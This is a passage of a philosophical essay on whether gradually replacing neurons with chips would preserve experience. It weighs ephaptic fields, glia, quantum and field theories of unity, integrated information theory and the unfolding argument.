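Papaioannou goes further in the robot example, arguing that because the robot behaves the same way with either amplifier, its red qualia cannot be a specific property of the LM741. This does not follow from the robot's behaviour alone, since the robot might have lost its red qualia along with the chip and still behaved as before. The glycine example has the same gap. It shows that a person could keep reporting redness without glutamate, but Papaioannou says it falsifies the theory that any particular material is necessary for redness.

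Clark makes a similar unsupported inference. He agrees with Allsop that a substituted binding system could not detect that someone had reversed its qualia, and says this proves his own point. Since neither an observer nor the subject could tell that anything had happened, he concludes that the reversal makes no difference of any kind. But unless people can always tell when their experiences differ, the subject's inability to tell doesn't imply that her experience is the same.

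Papaioannou sees that the argument is incomplete. He assumes for the sake of argument that artificial neurons lack redness and asks how the person could fail to notice. He later compares qualia to hammering. People can make hammers out of many materials because hammering is just something a hammer does. He thinks qualia are equally inseparable from behaviour, because otherwise there could be a partial zombie, a person who has lost some of her experience but still behaves as if she had not. He says Allsop has agreed that this is absurd. But the comparison will not persuade anyone who doubts that redness is something a system does. They might say that redness is more like the steel in a hammer than like the hammering.

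The missing premise is that a rational person who is paying attention could not be badly wrong about her own experience. Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) show in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument* that this is not obvious. In their version of Chalmers's switch between red and blue, a man called Bob changes from his own visual cortex to a silicon copy. They argue that his experience can change without his experiencing the change. If Bob uses the same cortex to remember the apple as he does to see it, then after the switch he will both see and remember it as blue, so it will not seem to him to have changed.

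Van Heuveln and colleagues also object to the idea that the rest of Bob's brain looks at qualities supplied by the visual cortex, as if it had an inner eye. They are criticising Chalmers, but the objection seems to apply even better to a comparator that inspects the redness of its inputs. In their view, the whole physical system has the experience.

Their point about memory helps less with the eight spots, because the woman sees them all at once and does not need to remember how any of them looked before. Anyone who accepts the proof but thinks that redness belongs to glutamate must therefore say that she looks at eight spots, one of which looks green to her, and sincerely reports that they all look red.

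## Whether the brain divides into replaceable parts

The proof that a locally equivalent part leaves the rest of the system unchanged holds only if the list of that part's influences is complete. Neurons receive and send signals at synapses, but they also lie in conductive fluid, release chemicals that drift past their targets, and depend on other cells for fuel. Thought experiments about substitution usually include only the synaptic signals. A chip that reproduced only those signals would not be locally equivalent to a neuron, and a person might notice the replacement for reasons unrelated to redness.

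### Electric fields

Current flowing across a neuron's membrane changes the voltage in the fluid outside, which slightly changes the voltage across the membranes of nearby neurons. Neuroscientists call this ephaptic coupling. The voltages outside neurons in the cortex are only about 100 microvolts, according to *Ephaptic coupling in white matter fibre bundles modulates axonal transmission delays*, so researchers have often considered their influence negligible.

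Anastassiou, Perin and colleagues (2011), in *Ephaptic coupling of cortical neurons*, measured how electric fields affect neurons in slices of rat cortex. They placed up to twelve electrodes in and around the cells, blocked the synapses with drugs, and applied weak oscillating currents to the surrounding fluid. The resulting fields changed the voltage across a neuron's membrane by less than 0.5 millivolts, whereas a resting neuron needs a change of about 25 millivolts to fire. The fields did not make the neurons fire more often, but when the researchers injected current to keep a neuron firing a few times a second, the field changed when it fired.

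Anastassiou and colleagues explain how such a small voltage could do this. If synaptic input takes 100 milliseconds to raise a neuron's voltage by the 10 millivolts it needs to fire, and the field supplies 0.5 millivolts of that, the neuron fires about 100 × 0.5/10 = 5 milliseconds early. Slow fields had the most effect. At one cycle per second, a field of 0.74 millivolts per millimetre measurably affected the timing, but at 30 cycles per second the field had to be more than seven times as strong. When four neighbouring neurons were exposed to the same slow field, they tended to fire at the same point in its cycle.

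The fields in this experiment came from an electrode, though they were about as strong as those in living brains. There is also some evidence about neurons' own fields. *Neuron matters*, a review of electrical stimulation, traces the first clear evidence to the Mauthner cell of the goldfish. Closer to Truth's *Ephaptic coupling* cites a 2019 study by Chiang and colleagues, which found that slow activity can spread through a slice of hippocampus without synapses, apparently through the field. *Regular afferent activity and structural homogeneity gate ephaptic synchronization*, which recently simulated 100 nerve fibres in the spinal cord, found that removing the field's influence made impulses in different fibres less synchronised but left the intervals between impulses largely similar.

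There is good evidence that fields affect when neurons fire, but far less evidence about how much this matters to what a person perceives or does. Suppose a chip replaces the unit for the fourth of the eight spots on the strawberry, and releases glutamate at the right moments but produces no field. The neurons around it might fire a few milliseconds early or late. In the simple circuit that compares the spots, this would only delay the answer, and the woman would still say the spots were all the same. A brain that relied on more exact timing might make mistakes.

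An engineer could deal with this by adding electrodes that produce the missing field and sensors that respond to the fields of other neurons. A standard computer model would be a poor guide to the design, because most models leave out the two-way influence between the field and the membrane. Jæger and Tveito (2026) point this out in *Extracellular stimulation and ephaptic coupling of neurons*, and their model calculates the field and the membrane together.

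### Chemicals, glia and fuel

In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) quotes Ned Block on further ways that neurons affect one another. Some neurotransmitters spread slowly through the fluid between cells. Some neurons also have gap junctions, direct openings that let many types of molecules flow from one cell to the next. Block thinks it may be difficult or impossible to simulate all this in real time in a small space, but he sets the problem aside and grants that the replacement could succeed.

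Nitric oxide makes it particularly difficult to replace a neuron with a chip because it is a gas that passes through cell membranes, so it can reach cells that share no synapse with the one that released it. According to *The Limits of Artificial Consciousness*, a university essay on Chalmers's argument, nitric oxide helps synapses change with experience and helps blood vessels and glial cells work properly. A chip would have to produce it in the right amounts and respond to it when it arrived from elsewhere.

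Glial cells do more than support neurons. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), the philosopher Rosa Cao cites evidence that astrocytes, a type of glial cell, help regulate synapses. In fruit flies, they directly control some behaviour, including the startle response. Chalmers said that his series would replace glial cells too if they turned out to matter. But a surgeon who replaced only the neurons would have to make chips that living astrocytes responded to as they do to neurons.

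Replacing a neuron's fuel raises a similar problem. Cells get their energy from a molecule called ATP, which also carries signals between neurons and from astrocytes. A chip could run on a battery, but it would still have to release and detect ATP wherever the neuron had used it as a signal. The surgeon could not use another fuel molecule as the messenger without changing the receptors, and the same is true of glycine. Cao notes that neurons have receptors for both adenosine and guanosine, two related molecules, but that their effects only partly overlap.

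### How exact a copy has to be

A chip with all these inputs and outputs may still release a chemical a millisecond late, or a few molecules too many. Godfrey-Smith argues that philosophers have grown used to talking about perfect functional duplicates in a way that doesn't make sense. Two systems can be more or less functionally similar, but he thinks the question of how exact the timing must be for a duplicate to count as "perfect" is ill-posed. As a surgeon replaces more neurons, small differences will accumulate in the brain and in behaviour, and he says there is then no reason to believe that experience stays the same.

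The proof assumes exact equality, and small errors can grow. If an error in timing doubled every tenth of a second, an error of one microsecond would grow to about a millisecond after one second, because 2^10 = 1,024. No engineer could make the new brain repeat exactly what the old one would have done.

Godfrey-Smith reports Chalmers's reply that random noise affects every neuron, so even the original brain could not repeat its responses exactly. A neuron's response always falls somewhere within a range, and if the chip's response falls within the same range, the neuron could have given it too. The chip then differs from the neuron no more than the neuron differs from itself on different occasions.

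Godfrey-Smith answers that neurons also change through use, so they do not respond the same way twice to the same stimulus. Over time, these changes combine with the noise, and comparing single responses does not reveal their combined effect. He is right that a chip which matched a neuron's responses only on the day of the operation would soon stop matching it. But local equivalence covers every possible history of inputs, so it already requires the chip to change as the neuron would have. If the chip also produces every history of responses with the same probability as the neuron, no further difference can accumulate. His answer does show that the standard is very demanding and that real chips would meet it only approximately.

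Approximate equivalence may be enough for Chalmers's purposes. Even if the small differences add up until Joe, who is half chips, speaks a few milliseconds later than Chalmers would, he still says that the basketball players' uniforms are bright red. If his experience has faded to pink, the delay does not make his mistake less strange. Godfrey-Smith would need differences large enough to affect what Joe says or thinks about the colour, and the physics of timing alone does not imply that there will be any.

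### Imitating one neuron

The size of the artificial neural network needed to reproduce a neuron's output gives some idea of how complex the neuron's computation is. These networks consist of simple units, sometimes called point neurons, each of which adds up its inputs and responds to the total. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) trained such networks to reproduce the output of a pyramidal neuron, a large and common type of cell in the cortex.

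Researchers at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem needed a network with five to eight layers of units to model a single neuron, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021). *In the Spotlight*, from ELSC, the researchers' own centre, puts the total at about 600 to 900 point neurons. So a neuron does far more than add up its inputs. Still, 900 simple units is very few compared with the billions of transistors on a modern chip, and a different design might need even fewer.

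The network imitated a detailed computer model of a neuron rather than a living neuron, so it could not learn anything the model left out. It was also trained only to predict the neuron's electrical response to synaptic input, not to release nitric oxide or grow new synapses. This is good evidence that an artificial device could do one important part of a neuron's job, but it is not evidence about the whole job.

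Engineers have also made some progress with hardware. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* describes a circuit that Mahowald and Douglas built in 1991, which responds to an injected current with the same pattern of spikes as a cortical neuron. In 2020, Keene and colleagues connected an artificial device to living cells that release dopamine, and the dopamine changed the strength of the connection. Neither device replaced a neuron in a brain, but the second shows that an artificial part can exchange chemical as well as electrical signals with living tissue.

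### Whether only a neuron would do

Cao argues that the more jobs a part has, the fewer materials can do all of them. Many things can serve as a paperweight, but far fewer can also conduct electricity and serve as a meal. Because of how brains evolved, the processes that keep a neuron alive are closely connected to the ones that carry information. A substitute therefore has to meet many requirements at once, and perhaps nothing very different from a neuron can meet them.

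Cao's argument doesn't assume that the brain's material has any special mental power. She points out that a brain's greyish-pink colour is not one of its functional properties. Even so, probably no collection of green materials could do everything a brain does, so the laws of nature would rule out a green functional duplicate. Silicon might be unsuitable in the same way, without lacking any ingredient of consciousness.

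*The Limits of Artificial Consciousness* summarises a related argument about metabolism that Godfrey-Smith made in 2016. The chemical reactions that maintain a cell happen at the nanometre scale, in water, where molecules constantly collide at random. The cell's activities evolved to cope with this disorder, whereas a computer works in much more orderly conditions, so he thinks silicon is unlikely to reproduce those activities. In 2023, however, he wrote that an artificial system might be a candidate for consciousness without being alive or made of the same materials as an animal, provided its hardware was closer to a nervous system than a present-day computer is.

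The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta reaches a similar conclusion about chips. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* quotes her as saying that a perfect input-output equivalent of a neuron "would have to be something more like a duplicate". But the paper defines duplicates relative to a scientific model of the original. A duplicate must have the measurable properties that the model describes and work by the same causal processes. An artificial heart can meet this standard without being a natural heart, so an artificial neuron might meet it too.

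Chirimuuta also sees room for substitution at a larger scale. Cao quotes her comparison of a nervous system to a tornado, which keeps its spiral shape while the air in it constantly changes. The patterns that matter may survive changes in individual cells, and a substitute could then preserve them without copying every cell. Cao doubts this will work for a whole mind, but she is agnostic or even optimistic about very specific abilities in restricted conditions. Comparing the colours of eight spots might be one such ability.

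Even if only living cells can do a neuron's job, that gives Allsop limited support. Smigrodzki imagines a brain that uses the mirror image of the usual glutamate molecule and is made of living cells with nearly the same metabolism as ours. If engineers could replace ordinary neurons with those cells, Chalmers could apply his arguments to that series of replacements instead. And if redness belonged to ordinary glutamate, as Allsop supposes for simplicity, the new cells would lack it. The complexity of neurons is a reason to doubt that chips could replace them, but it doesn't suggest that any one ingredient is irreplaceable.

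*The Limits of Artificial Consciousness* concludes from the complexity of neurons that a system with the same organisation as a human brain could lack experience. This does not follow, because a brain made of chips that cannot do what neurons do is not a functional isomorph. Cao is more careful and says that her argument is compatible with organizational invariance.

### Waves, fields and quantum states

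Some theorists think replacing a brain's parts faces a more basic problem than the number of influences involved. They hold that a unified experience belongs to something spread across the brain, which nobody could assemble from separate units.

The Gestalt psychologists of the early twentieth century argued that people perceive organised wholes rather than sums of separate sensations. Steven Lehar, whose theory of perception Allsop draws on, attributes this to standing waves of electrical activity in brain tissue. He compares the brain to a musical instrument, with the waves similar to the vibrations of a drum. On his theory, chips that passed on synaptic signals but did not carry the waves would act like lumps of clay stuck to a drumskin. A few might do little harm, but many would distort the wave pattern, and the person would see things wrongly and say so.

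A drum's note depends on the whole skin, but someone could still replace a patch of it. Each small piece of skin moves according to how the skin around it pulls on it. If a device filled a hole in the skin and pulled on the edge exactly as the missing patch would have, however the edge moved, the rest of the skin would vibrate as before. So a pattern can belong to a whole system whose parts are replaceable.

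Brain rhythms are also central to Godfrey-Smith's account of experience, which combines them with the signals neurons send one another at synapses. He describes an experiment by Grabowska and colleagues (2020), who showed fruit flies a large object and a small one that flickered at different rates. Flies usually attend to the larger object. When the researchers activated a reward circuit to make the smaller one more interesting, a rhythm of 20 to 30 cycles per second in the fly's brain locked on to the smaller object's flicker. This links the rhythm to attention, but it doesn't show that the rhythm unites a fly's experiences, if flies have any, and synchrony has a poor record as an explanation of feature binding. If such rhythms matter, a chip that didn't take part in them could disturb attention, which an experimenter could detect.

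Johnjoe McFadden goes further and identifies consciousness with the brain's electromagnetic field. The field combines the effects of many neurons in one physical thing, and McFadden holds that it also influences when they fire. If chips without fields gradually replaced the neurons, he should expect the person's consciousness to diminish and her behaviour to change as the field lost its influence. The rat experiments are evidence that a field can influence firing, but not that it is conscious.

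In *Are Qualia Computations or Substances?*, Jones and LaRock similarly hold that qualia and their binding come from "neural electrochemical substances", which include both the field and the detectors in sensory cells. Their view is closer to Allsop's than McFadden's is, because a substitute that reproduced the field but not the detectors might change the quality of an experience. But the person's reports would change only if the new detectors also affected the rest of the brain differently.

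On McFadden's theory, whether replacement preserves consciousness may depend on how much of the brain each device replaces. If electrodes in each chip reproduced a neuron's field everywhere outside the chip's casing, almost all of the brain's field would remain after the first replacements, so the person's consciousness should remain too. But the field inside each casing could be quite different from the field inside a neuron. If a surgeon replaced larger and larger regions with single devices, more and more of the space in the person's head would be inside a casing. A device that replaced the whole brain would only have to reproduce the signals to and from the body and the faint field outside its casing. The person would behave as before, although the field that McFadden identifies with her consciousness might be gone.

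If experience is a field, it is also unclear why one person's experience does not run into another's, since electromagnetic fields have no obvious edges. Andrés Gómez-Emilsson and Chris Percy call this the boundary problem. They propose that the shape of the field can close off one region from its surroundings, and that each such region is a single experience. The boundary would be a physical fact that does not depend on an observer's choice. A chip that disturbed the field might therefore split an experience in two, or leave part of it outside the boundary. They expect the shape of a field to have physical effects, as it does in solar flares, so the person's behaviour could change as well. The proposal is still a working hypothesis, and Gómez-Emilsson acknowledges that it has been strongly criticised.

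A replacement could still, in principle, preserve a closed region of a field. Fields, molecules and heat all spread from place to place, so they can affect things outside a block of tissue only by crossing its surface. An engineer who reproduced everything that crossed the surface would leave everything outside the block unchanged, including the part of any closed region that lies there.

The philosopher David Pearce suggests that neurons in different parts of the brain very briefly share a single quantum state, and that this shared state is the unified experience. Unlike the parts of a drum, entangled particles can't be fully described one at a time, because even a complete description of each particle leaves out some facts about the pair. The proof about replacement assumes that each part has its own state, so it doesn't apply to entangled parts as it stands.

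An ordinary chip could not replace one member of an entangled pair, because it could not hold its share of the joint state. A quantum device might, since physicists can transfer entanglement from one physical system to another. So Pearce's proposal would rule out many substitutes but not necessarily all. If neurons make any use of the entanglement, a person given an ordinary chip might lose some ability; otherwise she would behave as before.

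Parra (2025), in *It’s time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"*, offers one piece of evidence that quantum properties affect consciousness. He says that xenon, an anaesthetic, is much less effective in forms whose nuclei have spin, a quantum property, than in forms whose nuclei have none. Even if he is right, spin could affect a chemical reaction inside a cell without uniting distant neurons. The physicist Max Tegmark has argued that shared quantum states would break down far too quickly in warm brain tissue to affect how neurons work. Mitchell Porter, who once worked for Stuart Hameroff, a leading defender of quantum theories of consciousness, comments below Parra's post that evidence of a role for quantum biology in conscious thought is "still quite lacking".

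Derek Shiller raises a different worry in the same discussion. People believe and say that their experience is unified. If quantum effects unify it, some mechanism has to carry those effects up to the scale of beliefs and speech, and he sees no obvious one. Without such a mechanism, people's belief that their experience is unified would not depend on whether it is.

### The cost of larger parts

When a substitute leaves out an influence, the standard remedies are to add it to the interface or to replace a larger region that contains both its source and its target. Porter gives the first answer to Parra, saying that the extra processes in neurons require only a finer-grained substitute. Parra replies that this understates the detail needed. He says that one has to use a laser to reproduce everything a laser beam does, and argues that a computer might need longer than the age of the universe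 to simulate fields in enough detail.

But a substitute doesn't have to calculate a field if it can produce one. The laser example also helps Parra's opponents, because engineers make lasers out of ruby, gases and semiconductors. Requiring the right kind of process can still leave a choice of materials.

Replacing a larger region makes the interface easier to build in one respect. A cube with sides of length L has a surface area of 6L² and a volume of L³, so its surface-to-volume ratio is 6/L. A cube ten times as wide therefore has a tenth as much surface per neuron. Influences between neurons inside the cube no longer have to cross the interface. Many of the long fibres that connect distant regions would still cross it, which reduces the benefit.

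The drawback of larger blocks is that they leave fewer stages between the original brain and its replacement. If surgeons replace n blocks one at a time, there are n – 1 stages at which the brain is partly original and partly artificial. With one block for each of 10^11 neurons, there are nearly 10^11 stages. With ten blocks there are nine, with two hemispheres there is one, and if the smallest replaceable part is the whole brain, there are none.

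Chalmers's arguments lose force well before that point. If each block is a tenth of the brain, a sudden change in experience when one is replaced is less surprising, because far more than a single neuron has been swapped. With two blocks, the Dancing Qualia Argument faces the objection that flipping the switch creates a new person. With one block, there are no partly replaced brains, so Joe and Bill do not exist. Experience might then disappear in a single step without any strange discontinuity in nature, because every part of the brain would have changed in that step.

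Allsop's objection would also lose its test case, since no original comparator would ever receive input from a substitute. He would be right that surgeons could not replace the parts responsible for redness one at a time, but the reason would be that the parts of a brain affect one another in too many ways, not that a comparator had detected the missing redness.

The evidence doesn't suggest that brains are anywhere near this limit. The fields in the rat experiments shifted the timing of spikes by a few milliseconds, and such fields weaken with distance. Chemicals that drift between cells, and gases such as nitric oxide, must cross a region's surface to affect cells outside it. The only influence proposed so far that would bypass an ordinary interface is entanglement between neurons, for which there is little evidence. It is much more plausible that engineers could never build a good enough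 interface for a single neuron than that no region smaller than a brain has one.

### A substitute that works but has no unity

Cao's argument supports the claim that nobody can build an equivalent part, but not the claim that a brain made of such parts would lack unity. If she is right about neurons, an artificial brain would behave differently from the original, and its experience would be a separate question. Gómez-Emilsson defends the second claim in *Fixed Buckets Can’t (Phenomenally) Bind*. He thinks even a precise simulation of a brain would have no unified experience if it consisted of fixed, separate units.

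Gómez-Emilsson's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its present state and those of its eight neighbours. Some groups of cells form a "glider", a pattern that moves across the grid. Gómez-Emilsson argues that the glider does nothing beyond what its cells do. Observers pick it out because it helps them predict the grid, but nothing in the grid makes those cells one thing. He thinks adding more connections would not make them one thing either, since two gears that mesh closely are still two gears. In his view, a genuine whole would need units whose boundaries came from the system's own activity.

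He says the argument is not exactly about material, because a brain would also fail the test if it were only a network of neurons with fixed rules. That is why he looks for the brain's unity in the field. The comparison with the glider is persuasive about the Game of Life, where we know the complete rules, none of which involves gliders. It is less persuasive about experience, because someone who thinks a unified experience is a kind of organised activity will say that the activity exists whether or not an observer picks it out, just as a traffic jam exists although it consists of separate cars.

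Suppose, though, that Gómez-Emilsson is right about what unity requires. If a system of fixed units could still reproduce every effect that the brain's field has on neurons, a woman with such a brain would look at the eight spots and say she saw them all together, just as she did before the operation. He can reply that many small steps now cause the same words, instead of a single whole. But then someone could lose the unity of her experience and go on describing it sincerely and in detail.

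## Integrated information: same function, different unity

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory implies that two systems can behave alike even if only one has a unified experience. It is the most exact theory of this kind because it includes a procedure for calculating which parts of a system together form one conscious thing.

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, begin with properties they think every experience has, including unity. For example, someone who wakes up and sees her bed and a white wall does not see the left side of the scene separately from the right. They argue that nobody can conceive of an experience without unity, because trying to do so leads to thinking of two experiences, each unified. That seems right about any single experience, but it leaves open whether one brain could have two at once.

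They then look for a physical counterpart of this unity and propose that a system is one thing to the extent that dividing it would weaken its causal power over itself.

### Finding the weakest cut

The calculation starts from a table that gives, for every state the system could be in, the probability of each possible next state. It uses no information about what the parts are made of.

Take two units, A and B, each of which copies the other's last state. A is now on and B is off, so at the next step A will certainly be off and B will be on. To cut the link from B to A, the theory replaces B's signal with random noise. A's next state then depends on chance, and the probability of the original outcome falls from 1 to 1/2. The loss is

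φ = p × log₂(p / p_cut) = 1 × log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1,

where p is the probability of the outcome in the intact system and p_cut is its probability after the cut. Cutting both links lowers the probability to 1/4, a loss of 2. A matching calculation for the causes of the present state gives the same losses here. When the two calculations differ, the smaller result counts.

Integrated information is the loss from the cut that makes the least difference. Cutting off a single unit usually severs few connections, so comparing raw losses would tend to favor such cuts merely because they are small. The theory therefore divides each loss by the largest loss that the cut could have caused, which equals the number of possible connections it severs. In the example, both cuts cause a loss of 1 per possible connection. When cuts tie, the larger loss counts, so the pair has integrated information of 2.

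A one-way system scores 0. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, an earlier statement of the theory, gives the example of a light detector that switches an output on and off. The output has no effect on the detector, so putting noise in place of a return signal changes nothing. However many layers a one-way system has, the first has no causes within the system and the last has no effects there.

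Overlapping groups of units often each have some integrated information. Under the theory, only the group with the most is conscious, and every group that overlaps with it is excluded. Albantakis and colleagues illustrate this with three units that respond to one another with some randomness. All three score 0.13 as a group, two of them score 0.17, and one of those two scores 0.04 alone. The pair is therefore the conscious system, or "complex", and the third unit is part of its surroundings even though it interacts with the pair.

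Small changes in the connections can move this boundary abruptly. In another example, six units form a single complex, but after a slight modification four of them score 0.27 while all six together score only 0.15, so the other two are no longer part of the complex. Chalmers found it hard to believe that replacing one neuron could suddenly change experience, but this theory allows for that.

A second quantity, Φ, is meant to measure how much experience a complex has. It adds up the integrated information in all the ways that groups of units within the complex affect one another. A ring of six units, each copying the one before it, has a Φ of 7.65, while a more richly connected lattice of six units has a Φ of 11,452. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects that, by this measure, a simple error-correcting circuit would be vastly more conscious than a person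 if it were large enough. Tononi replied by defending the idea of a conscious grid. If a system that does almost nothing can have such a high Φ, that is a good reason to doubt that Φ measures experience. It is a weaker reason to doubt that unity requires feedback, since a theory could hold that without using Φ.

### Three ways to count coins

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis et al., 2022 preprint) compares three devices that open a tollgate after eight coins. Each has three on/off units and therefore eight internal states, and each coin moves it to the next state in a cycle. The devices differ only in how their units affect one another. Two have integrated information of 2, but one has a Φ of 21.01 and the other 3.64. The third has integrated information of 0 and splits into two smaller complexes.

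An ordinary binary counter can count coins without being integrated. Its first digit flips with every coin. The second flips only if the first was 1, and the third flips only if the first two were both 1. The first digit affects the other two, but they never affect it, so a cut that blocks only effects from them on the first digit makes no difference.

*Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) describes a similar pair of tollbooth circuits and traces the difference between them to the designer's initial choice of which pattern of three binary digits stands for each of the eight states. A random assignment happened to require feedback between the digits, while a careful one allowed all the influence to run one way. Because the assignment determines which wires the designer has to install, a choice of labels could, surprisingly, determine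 whether something is conscious.

None of this refutes the principle of organizational invariance. The three counters do the same job, but different rules connect their units, so they are not functional isomorphs at that level.

### One chip for each neuron, or one computer for all of them

Suppose a surgeon replaces each neuron with its own chip and connects the chips as the neurons were. If neurons are the units that matter, and each chip changes state with the same probabilities as the neuron it replaced, the table for the whole brain stays the same, and so does everything the theory calculates from it. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) accepts that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious as we are.

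A and B are fixed, separate units, but the theory treats them as one system because neither can be cut off without a loss. The theory therefore does not support Gómez-Emilsson's claim that such units could never have a unified experience.

The inside of each chip also matters, because Albantakis and colleagues require a unit to be more integrated than any system made from its own parts. Suppose a chip imitates a neuron by passing signals forward through a series of small circuits. The chip may be locally equivalent to the neuron, but as a whole its integrated information is 0, so it does not count as a unit. One would then have to calculate whether the small circuits in all the chips still formed one large complex. Papaioannou would be right that the person's reports stayed the same, but under the theory, that person's experience might not.

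Each chip must also remain able to respond while it is silent. In a network of five units, Albantakis and colleagues distinguish a unit that happens to be off from one that is forced to stay off. Only the first contributes to the complex, because it could have been on. The theory therefore implies that experience would end if a voltage clamp controlled every neuron, even if they all fired as before.

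Suppose instead that a conventional computer calculates what all the neurons would do and sends the right signals to the body. Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch argue in *Consciousness* (2014) that such a computer would not have the person's experience, however detailed the simulation. They suspect that it would break down into many tiny complexes, because each element of a digital circuit is directly connected to only a few others. The causal power that matters belongs to the physical machine, which has the same wiring whether it simulates a brain or calculates a payroll.

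*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) compares a small system of on-off units with a basic stored-program computer that simulates it exactly. According to *Only what exists can cause* (2022), the original system has four logic gates and forms a single complex, while the computer has 117 gates and its integrated information as a whole is 0. Some subsets of the computer form small complexes with very simple structures, which would be the same whatever the computer was simulating.

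The result shows what the theory implies about one very simple computer. It isn't independent evidence that computers lack experience, since someone can accept the whole calculation and still reject the theory. Tononi and Koch also offer an analogy: simulating a giant star does not bend space-time around the computer. But simulating a pocket calculator does add numbers, so the analogy supports their view only if having an experience is more like bending space-time than like adding.

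Chalmers disagrees with integrated information theory about a stage after the first chips, when a single clerk does the work of all the neurons. He thinks the experience continues at that stage. A conventional computer is much like this clerk. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) uses variations on gradual neuron replacement to criticise what the theory implies about such computers.

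### The unfolding argument

If the coin counters do the same thing, it is hard to see what experiment could confirm that their experiences differ. In *The unfolding argument* (2019), Adrien Doerig and colleagues turned this worry into an objection to a group of theories. *When philosophical nuance matters* explains that the group includes recurrent processing theory and integrated information theory, since both hold that consciousness requires recurrent connections, through which signals return to where they came from.

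Unfolding removes this feedback. A recurrent network uses the same units at every step. To unfold it, an engineer builds a separate copy of the units for each step and has each copy pass its results forward to the next. For example, a device could scan a row of eight spots on a strawberry by reusing one comparing unit and remembering whether every pair so far has matched. Unfolding it gives seven comparing units and a chain of gates, much like the eight-spot circuit that met Allsop's challenge. Both devices output "all the same" for the same strawberries, but signals in the unfolded one only move forward, so that device as a whole has zero integrated information.

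The argument runs as follows:

1. Researchers find out about a subject's experience from what the subject says and does.
2. For any recurrent network, there is a feedforward network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
3. So nothing that the subject says or does could show which kind of network is inside.
4. The theory implies that the recurrent network may be conscious, while the feedforward one cannot be.
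5. So the theory is either false or impossible to test.

Defenders of the theory accept the second step. Albantakis and colleagues write that an unconscious system could perform any behaviour of a conscious one, however complex.

Unfolding a brain would still be a huge task. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* suggests that matching even a few hundred milliseconds of activity might take "supra-astronomical resources". That looks too pessimistic if simple copying is enough. With one copy of 10¹¹ neurons for each millisecond, 300 milliseconds would take 3 × 10¹³ units, although 80 years would take about 2.5 × 10²³. The paper also notes that an unfolded network cannot repair itself and tends to behave differently from the original if someone interferes with it. So an unfolded brain would match the original only for a limited time and under limited conditions, which falls short of local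 equivalence. The binary counter avoids the time limit because each digit keeps its own state, so it can count coins for as long as it lasts.

According to *Time consciousness*, the argument also assumes that time comes in discrete steps. The two networks receive an input at one moment and give an output at a later one, and the argument ignores how each gets from input to output. Someone who thinks experience is a continuous process could say that the argument therefore leaves out what matters most. But that objection would not supply the missing test, since both networks would still give the same reports.

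The theory's best answer is that researchers should test it on people first. Albantakis and colleagues point out that the cerebellum has several times more neurons than the cerebral cortex but does not contribute to consciousness. The cerebellum's modular anatomy would explain this, because weakly connected modules form many small complexes. They also note that effective connections within the cortex may break down in early deep sleep, when people lose consciousness. They think it is reasonable to extend the theory to systems whose reports we cannot trust if it keeps explaining such facts better than its rivals do.

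This is a reasonable way to do science, just as it is reasonable for astronomers to draw conclusions about the insides of stars that nobody will ever visit. However, two theories might explain the human evidence equally well and disagree only about unfolded networks. Facts about sleep and the cerebellum show that feedback matters in brains as they are, but removing feedback from these brains also changes what people can do. The facts therefore do not show whether consciousness depends on the feedback itself or on the abilities it supports.

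*When philosophical nuance matters* questions the objectors' assumptions. Integrated information theory and recurrent processing theory both allow consciousness in machines with the right network structure, so one could see them as forms of functionalism that describe a system in fine detail. The objectors use a coarser description, in which two systems have the same function if their inputs and outputs match. Chalmers could side with either camp, because an unfolded network is not a functional isomorph of the original.

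Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel extended the objection in *Falsification and consciousness* (2020). Researchers test a theory of consciousness by comparing the experience they infer from a subject's reports with the experience the theory predicts from measurements of the subject's brain. Suppose they can replace the brain with a system that gives the same reports but leads the theory to predict a different experience. The inferred experience is the same for both systems, so the theory must be wrong about at least one of them. Kleiner and Hoel conclude that any theory whose predictions can vary independently of the reports is already false, provided the reports are accurate.

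Papaioannou's molecule G3 would be a substitution of this kind under the theory that redness belongs to glutamate. But a defender of that theory would deny that the reports remain accurate after the operation, and a defender of integrated information theory would say the same about the reports of an unfolded brain. The argument doesn't prove either defender wrong, but it shows that both have to treat the same words as good evidence in one system and as no evidence in the other.

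Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, claims to prove that no such substitutions exist for a broad class of functionalist theories. If a theory says that experience depends only on the functions that produce the reports, its predictions cannot change while those functions stay the same. This protects the theory from Kleiner and Hoel's argument, but it also makes the theory harder to test, because its predictions can never conflict with the reports.

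### Whether each part needs its own hardware

One can doubt the measure of integrated information and still think that something important is missing when a single processor does the work of every neuron. In *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*, Shiller (2026) calls the missing feature enbrainment. A system has it to the degree that particular pieces of hardware carry out the main parts of its algorithm, each piece keeps the same role over time, and no other system uses them.

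A chip that mines Bitcoin is strongly enbrained, because each of its circuits always performs the same part of one calculation. A website that supplies random numbers also has specialised hardware, but that hardware serves many unrelated users, so it doesn't belong to any one system in the way a neuron belongs to a brain. Shiller thinks human brains are fairly enbrained. For years, one area of the visual cortex handles edges and another specialises in faces, although some other regions contribute to many functions. In a conventional computer, the same few registers handle almost everything, and the data for one part of a program may move around in memory while the program runs.

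Enbrainment is different from integration. The Bitcoin chip has dedicated hardware for every step, but its integrated information is 0 if its signals only move forward. A brain with one chip for each neuron could have both enbrainment and integration. The computer that used 117 gates to simulate four had neither.

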